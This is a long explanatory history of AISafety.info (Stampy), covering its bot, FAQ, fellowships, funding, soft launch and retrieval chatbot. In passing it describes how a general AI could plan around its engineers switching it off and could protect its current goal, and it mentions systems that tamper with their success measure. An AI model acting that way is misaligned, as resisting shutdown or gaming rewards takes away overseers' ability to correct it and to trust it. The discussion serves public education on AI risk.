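# The 2023 soft launch of AISafety.info, the AI safety FAQ known as Stampy

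## How a bot for YouTube comments became a FAQ with 280 answers, 2020 to 2023

AISafety.info is a website that answers questions about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. On 5 October 2023, Steven Kaas and collaborators published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023) on the online forums LessWrong and EA Forum. They announced that the site had 280 live answers and was ready for readers' criticism before a launch to the general public.

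The site's full name is Stampy's AI Safety Info. Stampy began as a bot that Rob Miles ran on a chat server to deal with questions from the comments on his YouTube videos. Miles is a science communicator who explains AI safety research. Patreon supporters and a Long-Term Future Fund grant paid for his videos, so he did not need advertising income and could publish slowly. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), was astonished that some of the technical videos had close to a million views.

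Miles told Greenberg that an AI system that behaves like an agent has goals and chooses its actions to achieve them. Alignment means making those goals match what its designers and users intend. A mismatch does little harm in a narrow system. DeepMind's Go program beats every human player, but it deals only with the Go board, so if it has the wrong goal, its engineers can switch it off and try again. A general system acts in the same world as its engineers, so it can reason about their attempt to switch it off and plan around it, much as the Go program plans around an opponent's move. Miles believed that a bad outcome was the default, but his case for research did not depend on that. He argued that advanced AI would have a very large effect either way, and that nobody yet had a convincing technical account of why it would reliably do what people want.

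The FAQ covers less than the term "AI safety" might suggest. It deals mainly with the danger that future AI systems able to outsmart people will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction by failing to do what their designers and users intended. Using a chatbot to help commit a crime falls outside that scope, because the AI is following instructions. The site's stated purpose is to inform people about the risk, not to advocate a policy. Its editors try to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to mention every major position where those researchers disagree. This approach favors the field's view over that of people who think the whole worry is misplaced, since few people work on AI safety without taking the risk seriously.

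### The bot and its stamps

Miles built the bot because viewers enjoyed his videos but then went on with their lives. YouTube's comment sections were a poor place to keep them talking, so he opened a server on Discord, a chat platform where a community can run its own set of channels. At the time of the interview it had about a hundred members, all Patreon supporters, and he intended to let in more. Meanwhile, viewers were leaving more questions under the videos than he had time to answer well.

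The bot searched the YouTube comments for questions and posted one in a Discord channel every few hours. Members with varying expertise discussed the question until they had an answer they liked, and one of them then told the bot to send it. The bot published the answer as a reply on YouTube only after other members had given it enough "stamps", a type of emoji reaction. Miles wanted this check because the replies went out semi-officially on his channel. The stamps and the bot's name both come from an old video in which he imagined a machine whose only goal is to collect postage stamps, with disastrous results for everyone.

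The value of a member's stamp depended on that member's score, which came from the stamps other members had put on their answers. Someone who wrote answers that others thought good enough to send gained more say over what to send next. Greenberg compared this to PageRank, Google's early method for ordering search results, in which a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it, and Miles agreed that it was the same idea.

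The definition sounds circular, but it amounts to a set of linear equations, one for each member, and the bot passed them to NumPy, a standard mathematics library, to solve. Miles fixed his own score at 1 so that the numbers had an anchor. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose Miles gives three stamps to Ana and one to Ben. Ana gives all of hers to Ben. Ben splits his equally between Ana and Cy, and Cy gives none. Miles did not tell Greenberg how the bot converted counts of stamps into weights, so assume that each person's score flows to others in proportion to the stamps he or she gave them. Then:

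- Ana = 0.75 + 0.5 × Ben
- Ben = 0.25 + Ana
- Cy = 0.5 × Ben

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Ana = 0.875 + 0.5 × Ana, so Ana scores 1.75, Ben 2 and Cy 1. Ben scores higher than Ana, although Miles gave him a third as many stamps, because Miles rates Ana highly and she gave stamps only to Ben. Miles had based the system on his own taste but kept no veto. If a stamp on a draft is worth its giver's score, one stamp from Ben now counts as much as two from Miles.

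He told Greenberg he was not sure the anchor was strictly necessary, but he wanted it because it was his channel. This weighting does need an anchor, because without one the equations hold even if everybody scores zero. Another problem would arise if Ben gave all his stamps back to Ana. Each of their scores would have to exceed the other, so the equations would have no solution. PageRank avoids this problem by letting each page pass on only part of its score. A scoring system for a server of a hundred people needs a similar discount, because two friends might easily stamp only each other.

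Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for people in the field, later made EigenKarma, a general system based on the same principle. Readers of the post *EigenKarma* (2023) raised objections that also apply to the bot. One commenter understood from the system's documents that it divides each user's trust in proportion to the upvotes they give, as the example above assumes. EigenKarma gives every user a personal set of scores, calculated outward from the people that user has upvoted, whereas Miles's bot calculated a single set outward from him. The developers also ran a sister version on at least one Discord server, with public scores that started from a community's core members.

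One commenter complained that such a system treats liking what someone writes as trusting how that person votes. This is a serious problem for general social media, since people who write well may upvote rubbish, and the developers conceded that they did not know how closely the two are related. It mattered less for the bot, because writing a good answer about AI safety and recognising one take much the same knowledge. Another commenter expected the system to favour prolific users. If a reader upvoted 20 of one person's 200 posts and all five of another's, the system would record more trust in the first person. The bot had no obvious defence against this. Rewarding output may be acceptable in a volunteer project short of answers, but it gives the busiest members the most influence over what goes out under Miles's name.

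### From replies to a FAQ

A reply under a YouTube comment reaches the person who asked and perhaps a few other readers, but anyone who later has the same question can read a stored answer. A project member wrote in early 2023 that the team had been building towards a FAQ platform for three years, which puts the start at about 2020, before Miles described the bot to Greenberg.

The answers first accumulated on a wiki, where almost anyone could write them. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* describes how four students new to AI, from an effective altruism group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, wrote entries for Stampy's Wiki. Each worked three hours a week for six weeks, about 72 hours in total. They reported that writing for a real audience held their interest better than ordinary study, and the developers added features after watching them use the software.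 The organisers inferred that anyone willing to learn could do the same, but four satisfied volunteers are weak evidence for that. The evaluation also covered only how engaged the students felt, not whether their answers were correct.

By late 2022 the team was gathering questions through threads on the EA Forum, intended to be monthly, that invited readers to ask anything about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to act across a very wide range of tasks), including things they were embarrassed not to know. To protect beginners, the organisers did not require them to search for an existing answer first, and asked people to think very carefully before downvoting a question. They also asked for only one question per comment. They encouraged those who replied to link to an existing Stampy answer where there was one, and to improve it if they could. The team told participants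 that it would use their questions and answers in the FAQ.

Some of that material was hard to turn into a short answer. In one thread, a commenter asked why alignment researchers talk only about human values and leave out those of other animals. The usual reply was that the hard part is getting a system to hold any chosen values reliably, so whose values they are matters little for the technical work. The questioner objected that billions of people want incompatible things, that some of them would gladly use an AI to kill others, and that a system aligned with one such person would endanger everybody else. Another participant answered that a single person already has conflicting wants, so a method that could satisfy one person properly would have solved most of the problem of satisfying many. They did not settle the question, and an editor who used only the most popular reply would have misreported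 the discussion. The site's policy of mentioning all major positions makes such an entry slower to write and longer to read.

The team also changed its mind about the name. Early readers warned that a stamp-collecting robot would look too frivolous to serious people, so the developers built a more sober version of the site as Alignment.Wiki and then moved it to AISafety.info. They kept the robot, and StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the public code page for the website, still offers stampy.ai as a more playful version for readers who find existential risk too grim.

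*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) says that FAQs tend to be either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. To avoid this, the developers designed the site to hold many answers but show only a few at a time. A visitor first saw a handful of example questions. Clicking on one opened its answer and added related questions to the same page, and clicking on one of those brought up more, so readers could keep exploring without opening a dozen browser tabs. The writers listed the related questions for each answer, so the quality of a reader's path depended on their choice of links as well as their prose.

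Readers with a particular question could type it into a search box. This semantic search used a language model to compare the meaning of their question with that of the stored questions, so they could find an entry without guessing its wording. For example, "Why not just switch it off?" could lead to an entry on shutting down a misbehaving AI even if the two shared hardly any words. If no entry suited, readers could submit their question to the editors. Searching and clicking through related questions both depended on the size of the collection. In a small FAQ, a search mostly returns near misses, and a reader who clicks through related questions soon runs out of them.

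The answers were stored as Google Docs. A program imported them into Coda, an online tool that combines documents with databases, and the website took its text from there. Visitors who spotted an error could suggest a correction in the document itself, which made contributing easy but meant that editors regularly had suggestions to review. The setup suited a project whose developers were volunteers.

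### Paying people to write

By early 2023 the software worked and the site had what the project called a good amount of seed content, but the team said it was not yet a comprehensive resource. The site still lacked finished writing, so the project started the Distillation Fellowship to pay people to rewrite scattered or technical material as short, clear explanations. It offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work, a total of at most $37,500. Rick Schwall of the charity Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens had approached the project and offered to fund it.

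The organisers justified the spending by arguing that directing newcomers to the right part of the field takes a lot of knowledge that is hard to acquire, so most people who could do it are busy or hard to find. With one well-stocked site, anyone could send the same link to a curious friend, a sceptic or a would-be researcher. The organisers also wanted the site to host documents that would need constant upkeep, including an overview of what each organisation in the field was working on and an index of videos. They saw writing for the site as training for aspiring researchers, who would learn the arguments by explaining them.

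A commenter asked whether two earlier contests for AI safety arguments and public materials had inspired the fellowship. A project member replied that they had not, and that the contests had lacked a clear outlet for what people produced. The project had its own platform, and Miles could direct a large audience to it once the content was good enough.

Applicants had to do the work unpaid before they could receive a stipend. They joined Miles's Discord server, wrote new answers or improved old ones, and commented on each other's drafts until 6 March. Anyone could suggest changes to any document, but contributors had to earn the right to edit the whole collection directly. Writers asked other contributors for feedback on their drafts, then asked for a reviewer when a draft seemed ready. The organisers chose fellows for the quality and consistency of their contributions, their help to other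 writers and their ideas for developing the site. They measured helpfulness partly by stamps, the reaction that had earlier decided which replies went to YouTube.

This way of hiring let the organisers see each candidate do the actual work with their future colleagues, and the site kept the results whether or not the candidate won a place. It was harder on the applicants. People with free weeks and savings could build up a stronger record than people with jobs or children, and those who missed out got nothing for their work. The organisers did say they would take it into account if somebody could set aside only a shorter period.

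During the first fellowship, the writers began posting lists of their new answers on the forums, starting with one for March 2023. A reader commenting on the second list, *Stampy's AI Safety Info new distillations 2*, suggested turning the lists into a newsletter for beginners.

The second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October at the same monthly rate, with at least five places and possibly some part-time ones. For this round, the organisers condensed the unpaid trial into a weekend write-a-thon, held from 16 to 18 June with Apart Research, which runs research hackathons. Kaas led it online. Participants picked questions from the project's list of unwritten entries, or proposed their own, and worked on them over Discord and in a virtual meeting space. The four best entries won $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry drawn at random won $200.

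The organisers chose the next fellows mainly for writing good articles and helping other participants. They encouraged people to work together but wanted one person in charge of each entry, because joint work made it harder to tell who deserved the credit. They also asked applicants to rank the people they would most like to work with, which helps identify someone who improved everyone else's drafts but finished few of their own, and so would be missed in a count of stamps.

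A second write-a-thon followed in August. Kaas and his collaborators scheduled a third, again as a possible way into a fellowship, for 6 to 9 October, starting the day after they published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. By then the project had 280 answers on the site and hundreds more in draft.

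## The October 2023 announcement and the replies to it

Kaas posted the announcement under his username, steven0461, three days after the second fellowship ended. He copied it to the EA Forum by hand so that both versions would credit his co-authors. It eventually reached 120 points on LessWrong and 57 on the EA Forum. Points are upvotes minus downvotes, with extra weight for established users' votes, so the regulars of both forums evidently welcomed the project. The LessWrong thread has only nine comments, four of them by Kaas, and the EA Forum thread has two.

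In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team described a single resource for every audience, which would introduce beginners to the basic ideas, answer objections, and direct others into research or useful projects. A FAQ can serve such different readers fairly well once they have picked a question, because a beginner and a would-be researcher will pick different ones, but the front page is harder to write because everyone starts there.

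### What the team wanted from readers

Most of the post was a request for criticism. The team listed six questions in rough order of priority, starting with where the answers contained errors of fact or logic, especially ones that were hard to spot. The next four asked about missing information, passages that were hard to understand, ways to make the writing more engaging, and other oversights. The last asked for ideas for new questions. The editors had hundreds of unfinished drafts and hardly needed more topics, but any error they missed would reach far more people once Miles sent his viewers to the site.

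An edit button on each answer opened its Google Doc for comments. Readers could comment without a Google account, but using one attached their name to the comment. They could give feedback on the site as a whole by filling in a form or replying to the post. The team also invited specialists to arrange a call and advise on the answers in their area. Usually only someone who works on a research programme will notice a subtle mistake about it.

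The team directed people who wanted to write, edit or have longer discussions to Miles's Discord server. Kaas, who appears on LessWrong as Steven K, acknowledged in another comment that the server would be more useful to learners if more people willing to explain things were regularly there.

In the post, the team said that the website's front end had room for improvement and asked for opinions on a planned redesign. They hoped a reader would volunteer to lead the redesign so that it would be finished sooner. They planned to follow it with a more thorough overhaul that would make a chatbot specialising in alignment more prominent.

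The team then gave five plans, all of which depended on money and volunteers' time:

1. Use the feedback to improve the answers, then launch to the wider public once the team was confident that the site was ready.
2. Run more Distillation Fellowships, with an announcement about the third to come soon.
3. Hold more write-a-thons, including the one that began the next day.
4. Improve the front end.
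5. Get the chatbot, then a prototype, ready to go into the main interface.

Only the write-a-thon had a date. The team did not say what would make the site ready for the public, such as a specialist having checked a certain share of the answers. This left the team free to hold back a weak site, but it also kept outsiders from knowing how far away the full launch was.

### Staff, money and visitors

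Kaas and his co-authors left out the project's history, budget and visitor numbers. They also did not mention mistakes, such as errors editors had already found in published answers. Knowing about these would have helped readers judge how many errors remained. Some of the missing information is in *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application the team posted on Manifund in the same period. Manifund is a website where projects publish requests for money and potential donors can question them in public.

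According to the application, Miles was to be the quality control manager. Kaas led the fellows, a group of five to ten people working remotely, and developed the procedures for keeping answers accurate and readable. A community manager known as plex had kept the project going for two and a half years. Chris Canal, who had experience in software management and machine learning, was ready to lead the developers and improve the website using research on its visitors.

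Canal's place in the application seems inconsistent with the announcement's call for a volunteer to lead the redesign. A lack of money probably explains this, since the team had funds for writers but not for developers. It told Manifund that it would spend a modest sum on further fellowships and would consider hiring developers and a chief executive only if it received a larger one.

When a LessWrong reader asked who had funded the site, Kaas replied by quoting the application. The project had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, the charity that had offered to fund the first fellowship, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on existential risks. Both sums were for fellowships. *April 2023*, the fund's grant report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $54,962 to Miles in March 2023 for additional fellows.

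At $2,500 a month, $100,000 pays for 40 months of one person's full-time work. Two five-person fellowships would use 30 of those months. Dividing the $100,000 by the 280 live answers gives about $360 per answer, but this is only a rough guide to the cost, because fellows also worked on the hundreds of drafts and unpaid volunteers had written some of the material.

Lightspeed Grants, a new funding programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, had offered another $75,000 for a further fellowship. Most of the money for the programme's first round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Oliver Habryka (2023) promised a short application form and an answer within 14 days for those who needed it. To make that possible, selected people could commit money to a project before the main round had finished, and the organisers would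 later raise or lower each person's budget according to how valuable those early grants seemed. The FAQ's $75,000 was one of these early grants. One of the past grants Habryka cited as a model for applicants was $82,000 to Miles for videos, podcasts and building a community to help newcomers get involved.

The team had also asked Lightspeed for a larger sum to pay developers, but Lightspeed had not accepted the request. About 600 applicants had asked for some $150 million in a round with an initial budget of $5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which reported Lightspeed's grants alongside its own, later listed $99,000 for Stampy's AI Safety Info, including the original $75,000. It also listed a separate $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info" without giving its purpose.

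In October 2023 the team was also waiting to hear from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder. The team's existing support came from a small circle of people. Habryka, for example, was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and also announced Lightspeed. Such a project can win several grants quickly if a few people think well of it, but it has few other funders to ask if they change their minds.

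Kaas gave visitor numbers only after Rachel Weinberg asked, in a comment on the Manifund application, how many people used the site, how long they stayed, who they were and how it helped them. He said the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, not counting any from the soft launch. He thought this figure was a poor guide to the longer term, because the team had been improving the front page and the answers and had made almost no effort to attract readers. He did not say how long people stayed or who they were.

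Over the summer another project member had put the traffic at about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's addresses, while Kaas had called it "pretty low". The difference between the two figures does not establish a decline, because Kaas's number may cover only the main address and the larger one may count people twice if they visited both AISafety.info and stampy.ai. Neither figure separates people who read several answers from people who left after a few seconds.

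A reader on the EA Forum asked how many people used the site each day, and nobody from the team answered in the thread. The site had 15,000 visitors a month, and each came on at least one day, so the average must have been at least 500 a day. That was a respectable audience for a site with little publicity, but small compared with that of Miles's most popular videos. If one in fifty viewers of a video with a million views followed a link to the site, it would gain 20,000 visitors, more than it then had in a month. The team therefore had good reason to look for errors before Miles made his announcement.

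Weinberg also asked whether the site did anything that the videos did not. Kaas said he did not know enough about the channel's strategy to compare them properly. He suggested that a written FAQ could cover more topics with less effort, link to many more resources and suit people who preferred reading. He expected other groups to bring in visitors too. The Campaign for AI Safety and the rebuilt AISafety.com, a separate site, planned to use the answers in their social media campaigns, and the team wanted to let outside websites embed its search function. Kaas also thought an article in Vox would probably mention the site soon.

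### How the team thought it could fail

The team told Manifund that the site might never attract enough readers to justify its cost, perhaps because the answers never became good enough for a full launch. It believed that the visible progress so far made this less likely. If it happened, donors would lose their money and the writers would have wasted some of their time, but the public would be no worse off.

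The team also worried that the site could lead people to make bad decisions by spreading the views common among AI safety researchers. Those views might turn out to be wrong, or rest on badly chosen concepts. Even if they were right, the site might convince readers that AI would be very powerful without convincing them that alignment was hard. Those readers would have less reason to be careful, and might reasonably decide to invest in an AI company or urge the government to build the technology before another country does.

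This worry qualifies the team's main argument to donors, which was that improving people's understanding of the risk makes a good outcome more likely under a wide range of assumptions about the strategic situation. That is plausible for readers who take in the whole argument about the risk, but visitors to a FAQ choose which answers to open. One of them might read about what future systems could do and never reach the entry on why those systems' goals might go wrong.

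The team could have tested for this. It already planned to use A/B testing, which shows different versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results, but the stated purpose was to make information easier to take in and share. A page about astonishing future machines might do very well on such a test and still have this problem, so the team would also have to ask visitors what they believed after reading.

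### Clarity, clutter and the public comments

The team had put errors of fact at the top of its list, but the public comments were mostly about clarity and the interface, and nobody in either thread pointed out a factual mistake. This is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, because the team had asked readers to put corrections in the Google Docs, and comments left there do not appear in the threads. A subtle error in one of 280 answers is also harder to notice than an awkward interface, since a reader has to open that answer and know the subject. Readers of these two forums know the field's arguments better than the general public does, and many accept them, so they are less likely to notice that the usual view is wrong than that an editor has misstated it.

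One LessWrong reader, who was not an AI expert, tried reading the introductory section, "New to AI Safety", as someone with no background would. It began by saying that AI systems had become increasingly capable, and the reader wanted to know what kind of systems these were and what they could do. It then said they might soon match or far exceed human skill in many areas, without explaining how. Next, it said such systems could bring great benefits but might also cause disasters, including human extinction, if their goals did not line up with human values. The reader thought a newcomer would probably give up at this point.

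If that was right, the introduction could cause the misunderstanding that the team had described to Manifund. A visitor who stopped reading there would have read two sentences about AI's growing power but not understood the one about its goals. The commenter offered to withdraw the criticism if the site was meant for people who already knew the fundamentals, but the team had said it was for everyone.

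Kaas thanked the reader and explained that a short overview has to leave some claims unsupported. Supporting them all would make it too long, and covering fewer claims would mean it was no longer an overview. He agreed that this section could take a little more text and some links. Links suit this sort of site because curious readers can follow them and others can skip them, but they would not have helped the newcomer who had no idea what kind of system the first sentence meant. An example or two in the text would have made that clear.

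The same reader found the glossary distracting. The site put a dotted underline beneath every instance of a technical term and showed a definition when a visitor moved the cursor over it, so "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) could be underlined several times in one paragraph. The reader suggested defining only the first instance. Kaas thought this reasonable and promised to pass it on, but pointed out that someone might meet an unexplained term later and not realise that an earlier instance had a definition. That problem is worse on a page where visitors can open answers in any order. Marking the first use in each answer would remove most of the underlines, and visitors would not need to have read another answer first.

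The longest complaint, from a second LessWrong reader, was about the expanding panels that held the answers. The reader expected that closing an answer would also remove the related questions it had added to the page, but they stayed. If someone opened an answer that added three related questions, then opened one of those and added three more, all six would remain after the first answer was closed. The only ways to clear them were to delete the end of the web address and reload, or to click the Stampy logo and start again.

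The reader also could not tell which question had led to which, and some seemed to have appeared at random. The reader might have enjoyed working through everything under an interesting topic on an ordinary website, but the panels discouraged this. The criticism was serious because the site was designed to keep people exploring from one question to the next.

Kaas agreed that the panels were confusing. The team already planned to change how they opened and closed, though he did not think it had settled the details. The "random" questions puzzled him. He said the page should show only questions that an editor had listed as related to an open answer or that were left over from an answer opened earlier, plus any that visitors called up with a "show more questions" option. Anything else would be a bug, and he asked for an example, but nobody posted one.

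The complaint may well come from related questions that stay behind after a reader closes an answer, since they soon seem to have come from nowhere. If so, removing them when the answer closed would have solved both problems, though readers would have lost any question they were saving for later. The commenter suggested using colours to distinguish the kinds of question, or indenting them in more than two levels so that each sat under its parent, but thought the team would learn more from user interviews and A/B tests than from any such suggestion.

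Another reader made a much smaller request, that the page scroll to show the full answer when someone clicked on a question. Somebody replied that they had not noticed the problem until they read the comment, but now considered it the worst thing about the interface apart from a badly aligned close button.

A reader on the EA Forum who liked the project said they had once wanted to build something similar as a questionnaire. It would have guided people through the main concerns and points of debate, instead of relying only on articles or an open-ended chatbot. Readers of an FAQ need some idea of what to ask, and a questionnaire would help with that. Someone who doubted that a machine could have goals could say so and go straight to the relevant argument, and a complete beginner could start with what an AI system is. But the writers would have to predict people's doubts, and anyone whose doubt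 was not listed would still need the search box or the chatbot.

The EA Forum comments also included two suggestions for the chatbot prototype. One was to make the column of text narrower, with 16-pixel type and more space between the lines. The other was to tell the language model to use standard formatting, so that its replies would have headings and bold text and be easier to skim.

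## The chatbot, from prototype to part of the site

In October 2023 the team was planning to build a chatbot into the main interface, because its editors could never answer every question. It told Manifund that the written answers covered the most common questions. An "automated distiller" would handle the "long tail" of uncommon ones by searching the alignment literature and summarising the results with citations. An editor can hardly spend days on a question that only one or two visitors ask each year, but such questions may add up to a large share of what people want to know. A chatbot can attempt any of them in seconds, but visitors see its answers without an editor having read them first.

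### From a $5,000 bounty to a public prototype

At the start of 2023 the project used language models only for search. One of its developers had also written a program that extracted answers from a passage of text, but recalled in *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023) that it was slow and that its answers of a few words always felt unsatisfying. On 1 March OpenAI let programmers use the model behind ChatGPT in their own software, so a small team could now generate answers in whole paragraphs.

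A LessWrong user called ArthurB then offered $5,000 for the best conversational agent built by the end of that month. Many people had just discovered existential risk from AI and were raising the same objections. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), the developer's slides, quotes ArthurB as wanting to speed-run everyone through "the bad alignment bingo". Some readers doubted that this needed a special chatbot. One expected carefully edited answers to remain much more valuable than even a fairly good bot, and another predicted that an unmodified GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would beat any custom system.

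The Stampy developer had only a couple of days for an entry and reused the existing search tools. Three students at McGill University built another entry, AlignmentSearch, which drew on the same collection of alignment texts. They cut the texts into passages of about 220 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and attached the author and title to each, so a user could ask what a particular researcher thought and find passages whose text never mentioned the researcher's name. The students judged the answers far better than those of ChatGPT on its own, and at least as good as those of GPT-4 or Bing, but they had compared examples by eye. A reader who tried the site found that it struggled with basic questions, and the students agreed that it sometimes did.

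ArthurB gave the prize to somebody else, but several of the entrants began working with Stampy's developers. Stampy's chatbot adopted three features from the other entries: detailed citations, suggested follow-up questions, and a step that rewrites a follow-up so that it makes sense by itself. The rewriting step helps when someone asks about switching off an AI and then types "Why not?", because a search for those two words would find nothing useful.

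The team announced the public prototype on 22 December 2023 in AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot*. At the time, it ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. Visitors could choose among three levels of complexity. The program retrieved the same passages for all three and changed only its instructions to the model. It also added human-written, one-sentence definitions of jargon and ended each reply with follow-up questions that led to the editors' answers. Those answers had a darker background to distinguish them from generated ones.

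### How the chatbot builds an answer

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program retrieves passages from a chosen set of documents and a language model uses them to answer. The model's own knowledge is limited to its training data and may be thin on a specialised subject, so retrieval gives it relevant text to use when answering.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. A program collects the documents, cuts them into passages of fixed size, and sends each passage to an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. In December 2023 the team used an OpenAI embedding model. By October 2025 the code page, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, specified one from the company Voyage AI and vectors of 1,536 numbers.

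When a visitor types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the program looks for the passages closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The dot product q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. After dividing by both lengths, the result depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. According to the code page, developers should set the index to use the dot product alone, which gives the same number when every vector has length 1.

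Suppose a visitor asks, "Why wouldn't an AI just give itself an easier goal?" The vectors below are invented for illustration and have three numbers each. The question's vector is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

| Passage | Vector | Length | Dot product with question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: why an agent would protect its present goal | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
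| B: systems that tamper with the measure of their success | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 16 | 16 / 25 = 0.64 |
| C: how much electricity AI data centres use | (0, 6, 8) | 10 | 24 | 24 / 50 = 0.48 |

C has the same dot product as A only because its vector is twice as long, so cosine similarity ranks C last. If the program takes the best two matches, it writes a prompt containing the question, passages A and B, and instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources. The language model might then reply, with a link to A, that an AI would judge a change of goal by the goal it has now, and would expect to achieve less of that goal if it switched. It might add, with a link to B, that some systems do learn to tamper with the measure of their success.

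The chatbot can link to a passage that is false, because cosine similarity measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true. A passage arguing the opposite of A could score just as well. The model can also write a sentence that neither passage supports and still put a link after it. A reader can catch an unsupported sentence fairly easily by opening the link, but recognizing a false passage takes some knowledge of the field.

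### What the chatbot searches

The quality of the answers therefore depends heavily on the collection. Participants in the sixth AI Safety Camp, a team research programme, first assembled it to map the field. They reported in *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI* that a classifier trained on alignment articles could find relevant ones they had missed. Stampy's volunteers later took over the collection, removed weaker material and wrote programs to fetch new articles.

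The volunteers' public page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents. These include research papers, readings from an introductory course, video channels, the FAQ and posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. The volunteers also automatically copied whole blogs, including those of DeepMind's safety researchers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the writer Gwern Branwen. They required forum posts to have a minimum number of points, and later also required certain subject tags. A script marks posts without the required tags for removal from the search index.

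For most of the collection, "curated" means that someone chose the source or that forum users voted for the post. Nobody checked all 14,271 documents for accuracy. Votes also reflect the opinions of the people who cast them, and the volunteers warn that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. Their warning is for developers who want to train models on the data, but a search of an unbalanced collection also tends to return unbalanced passages. The chatbot summarises whatever the search returns, whereas an editor writing for the FAQ can look for the missing side of a dispute.

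### Errors, complaints and actual use

The team said at the launch that the prototype might give inaccurate or inappropriate answers despite its references. It offered a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, where users could paste a bad answer with the question and citations. Some commenters thought people should simply be able to tell the chatbot what was wrong. A developer replied that the team kept logs of everything but had no way to pick the feedback out of them. The team still planned to add buttons for rating each answer, partly to compare different prompts.

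The announcement also promised automatic updates to give the chatbot new material. A reader later commented under *AI Safety Chatbot* that the dataset had not been updated, and that the bot lacked information about some of the sites on AISafety.com's map of the field and could not browse to them. This is a serious fault in a tool for newcomers, who often want to know which organisations exist now.

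In July 2023 the developers listed more thorough benchmark testing as unfinished work, but the team does not appear to have published any measurement of how often the answers or citations are wrong. The closest thing to an evaluation is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, informal notes by someone who watched every screen recording involving the chatbot from early June to the beginning of August 2024. By then the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude. One of its replies in July included this fact, followed by a made-up next question from the user.

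The reviewer traced nearly all the strange replies to a single bug and worked out a fix. The program gave the model a summary of the conversation so far, which wrongly included the question the model was about to answer. As a result, many replies began by referring to "the sources provided" when there were none. Other visitors got an error message or waited several minutes without getting a reply, and some references printed the authors' names twice. The chatbot resisted casual attempts to make it break its rules, which the reviewer credited to Claude, and people who used it in Spanish and Chinese seemed content with it.

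People outside the field asked a few sincere questions, including why a superintelligent AI would not just change its objective and whether a games programmer should move into AI safety. All the replies seemed satisfactory to the reviewer, though one person had to rephrase a question several times. This is mildly encouraging, but it is one person's impression of a handful of conversations, and the notes contain no record of anyone checking the answers against the cited sources.

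The recordings show more about what visitors did. Many left almost at once. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, and fewer went on to a second question, which was nearly always another suggestion. The team had built the chatbot for unusual questions, but most of these people clicked on common ones, for which an editor's answer would have worked at least as well. When one visitor typed in a standard question, the chatbot generated a reply even though the site already had a written answer, and the reviewer suggested matching such questions to the existing answers.

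According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy now gives the human-written answer when there is one and tries to generate an answer only when nothing matches. The team still warns visitors that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and tells them to check the sources when in doubt. The most common questions therefore get human-written answers, but the model has to handle the rare ones, for which it is likely to find fewer good passages.

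The developer of a rival chatbot, designed to persuade people that AI could kill everyone, wrote on LessWrong that he thought Stampy was good at returning written answers but did not perform well on very unusual questions. One of Stampy's developers replied that it had improved a lot at those, especially in a test version, although its answers were too dense for the average person. Both developers were comparing their own work with a competitor's. AISafety.info's later fundraiser, *Keep Stampy Alive*, promised a better chatbot "that MIRI is happy with".

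### Whether general-purpose assistants have replaced it

A reader commenting on the EA Forum copy of AISafety.info's launch post asked whether other projects and tools had superseded the chatbot. The reader wanted something similar for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, and linked to an attempt with NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Nobody from the team replied in the thread. When the site launched, ChatGPT users could already use a custom version loaded with the FAQ's questions and answers. The team preferred its own chatbot because it showed the sources more accurately.

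The general-purpose assistants of late 2026 are far stronger than the model behind the 2023 prototype. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users. It can browse the web, operate a computer and carry out professional work. An assistant that can browse can open a new paper on the day it appears, and can also read AISafety.info. For visitors who have such an assistant, a chatbot limited to a fixed collection has lost most of its original advantage.

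Such assistants still guess, and some do so often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or admitting that it does not know. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, roughly two thirds of the 32% it did not get right. These figures measure recall, so they do not show how often an assistant errs when it looks things up, and no comparable figure exists for Stampy.

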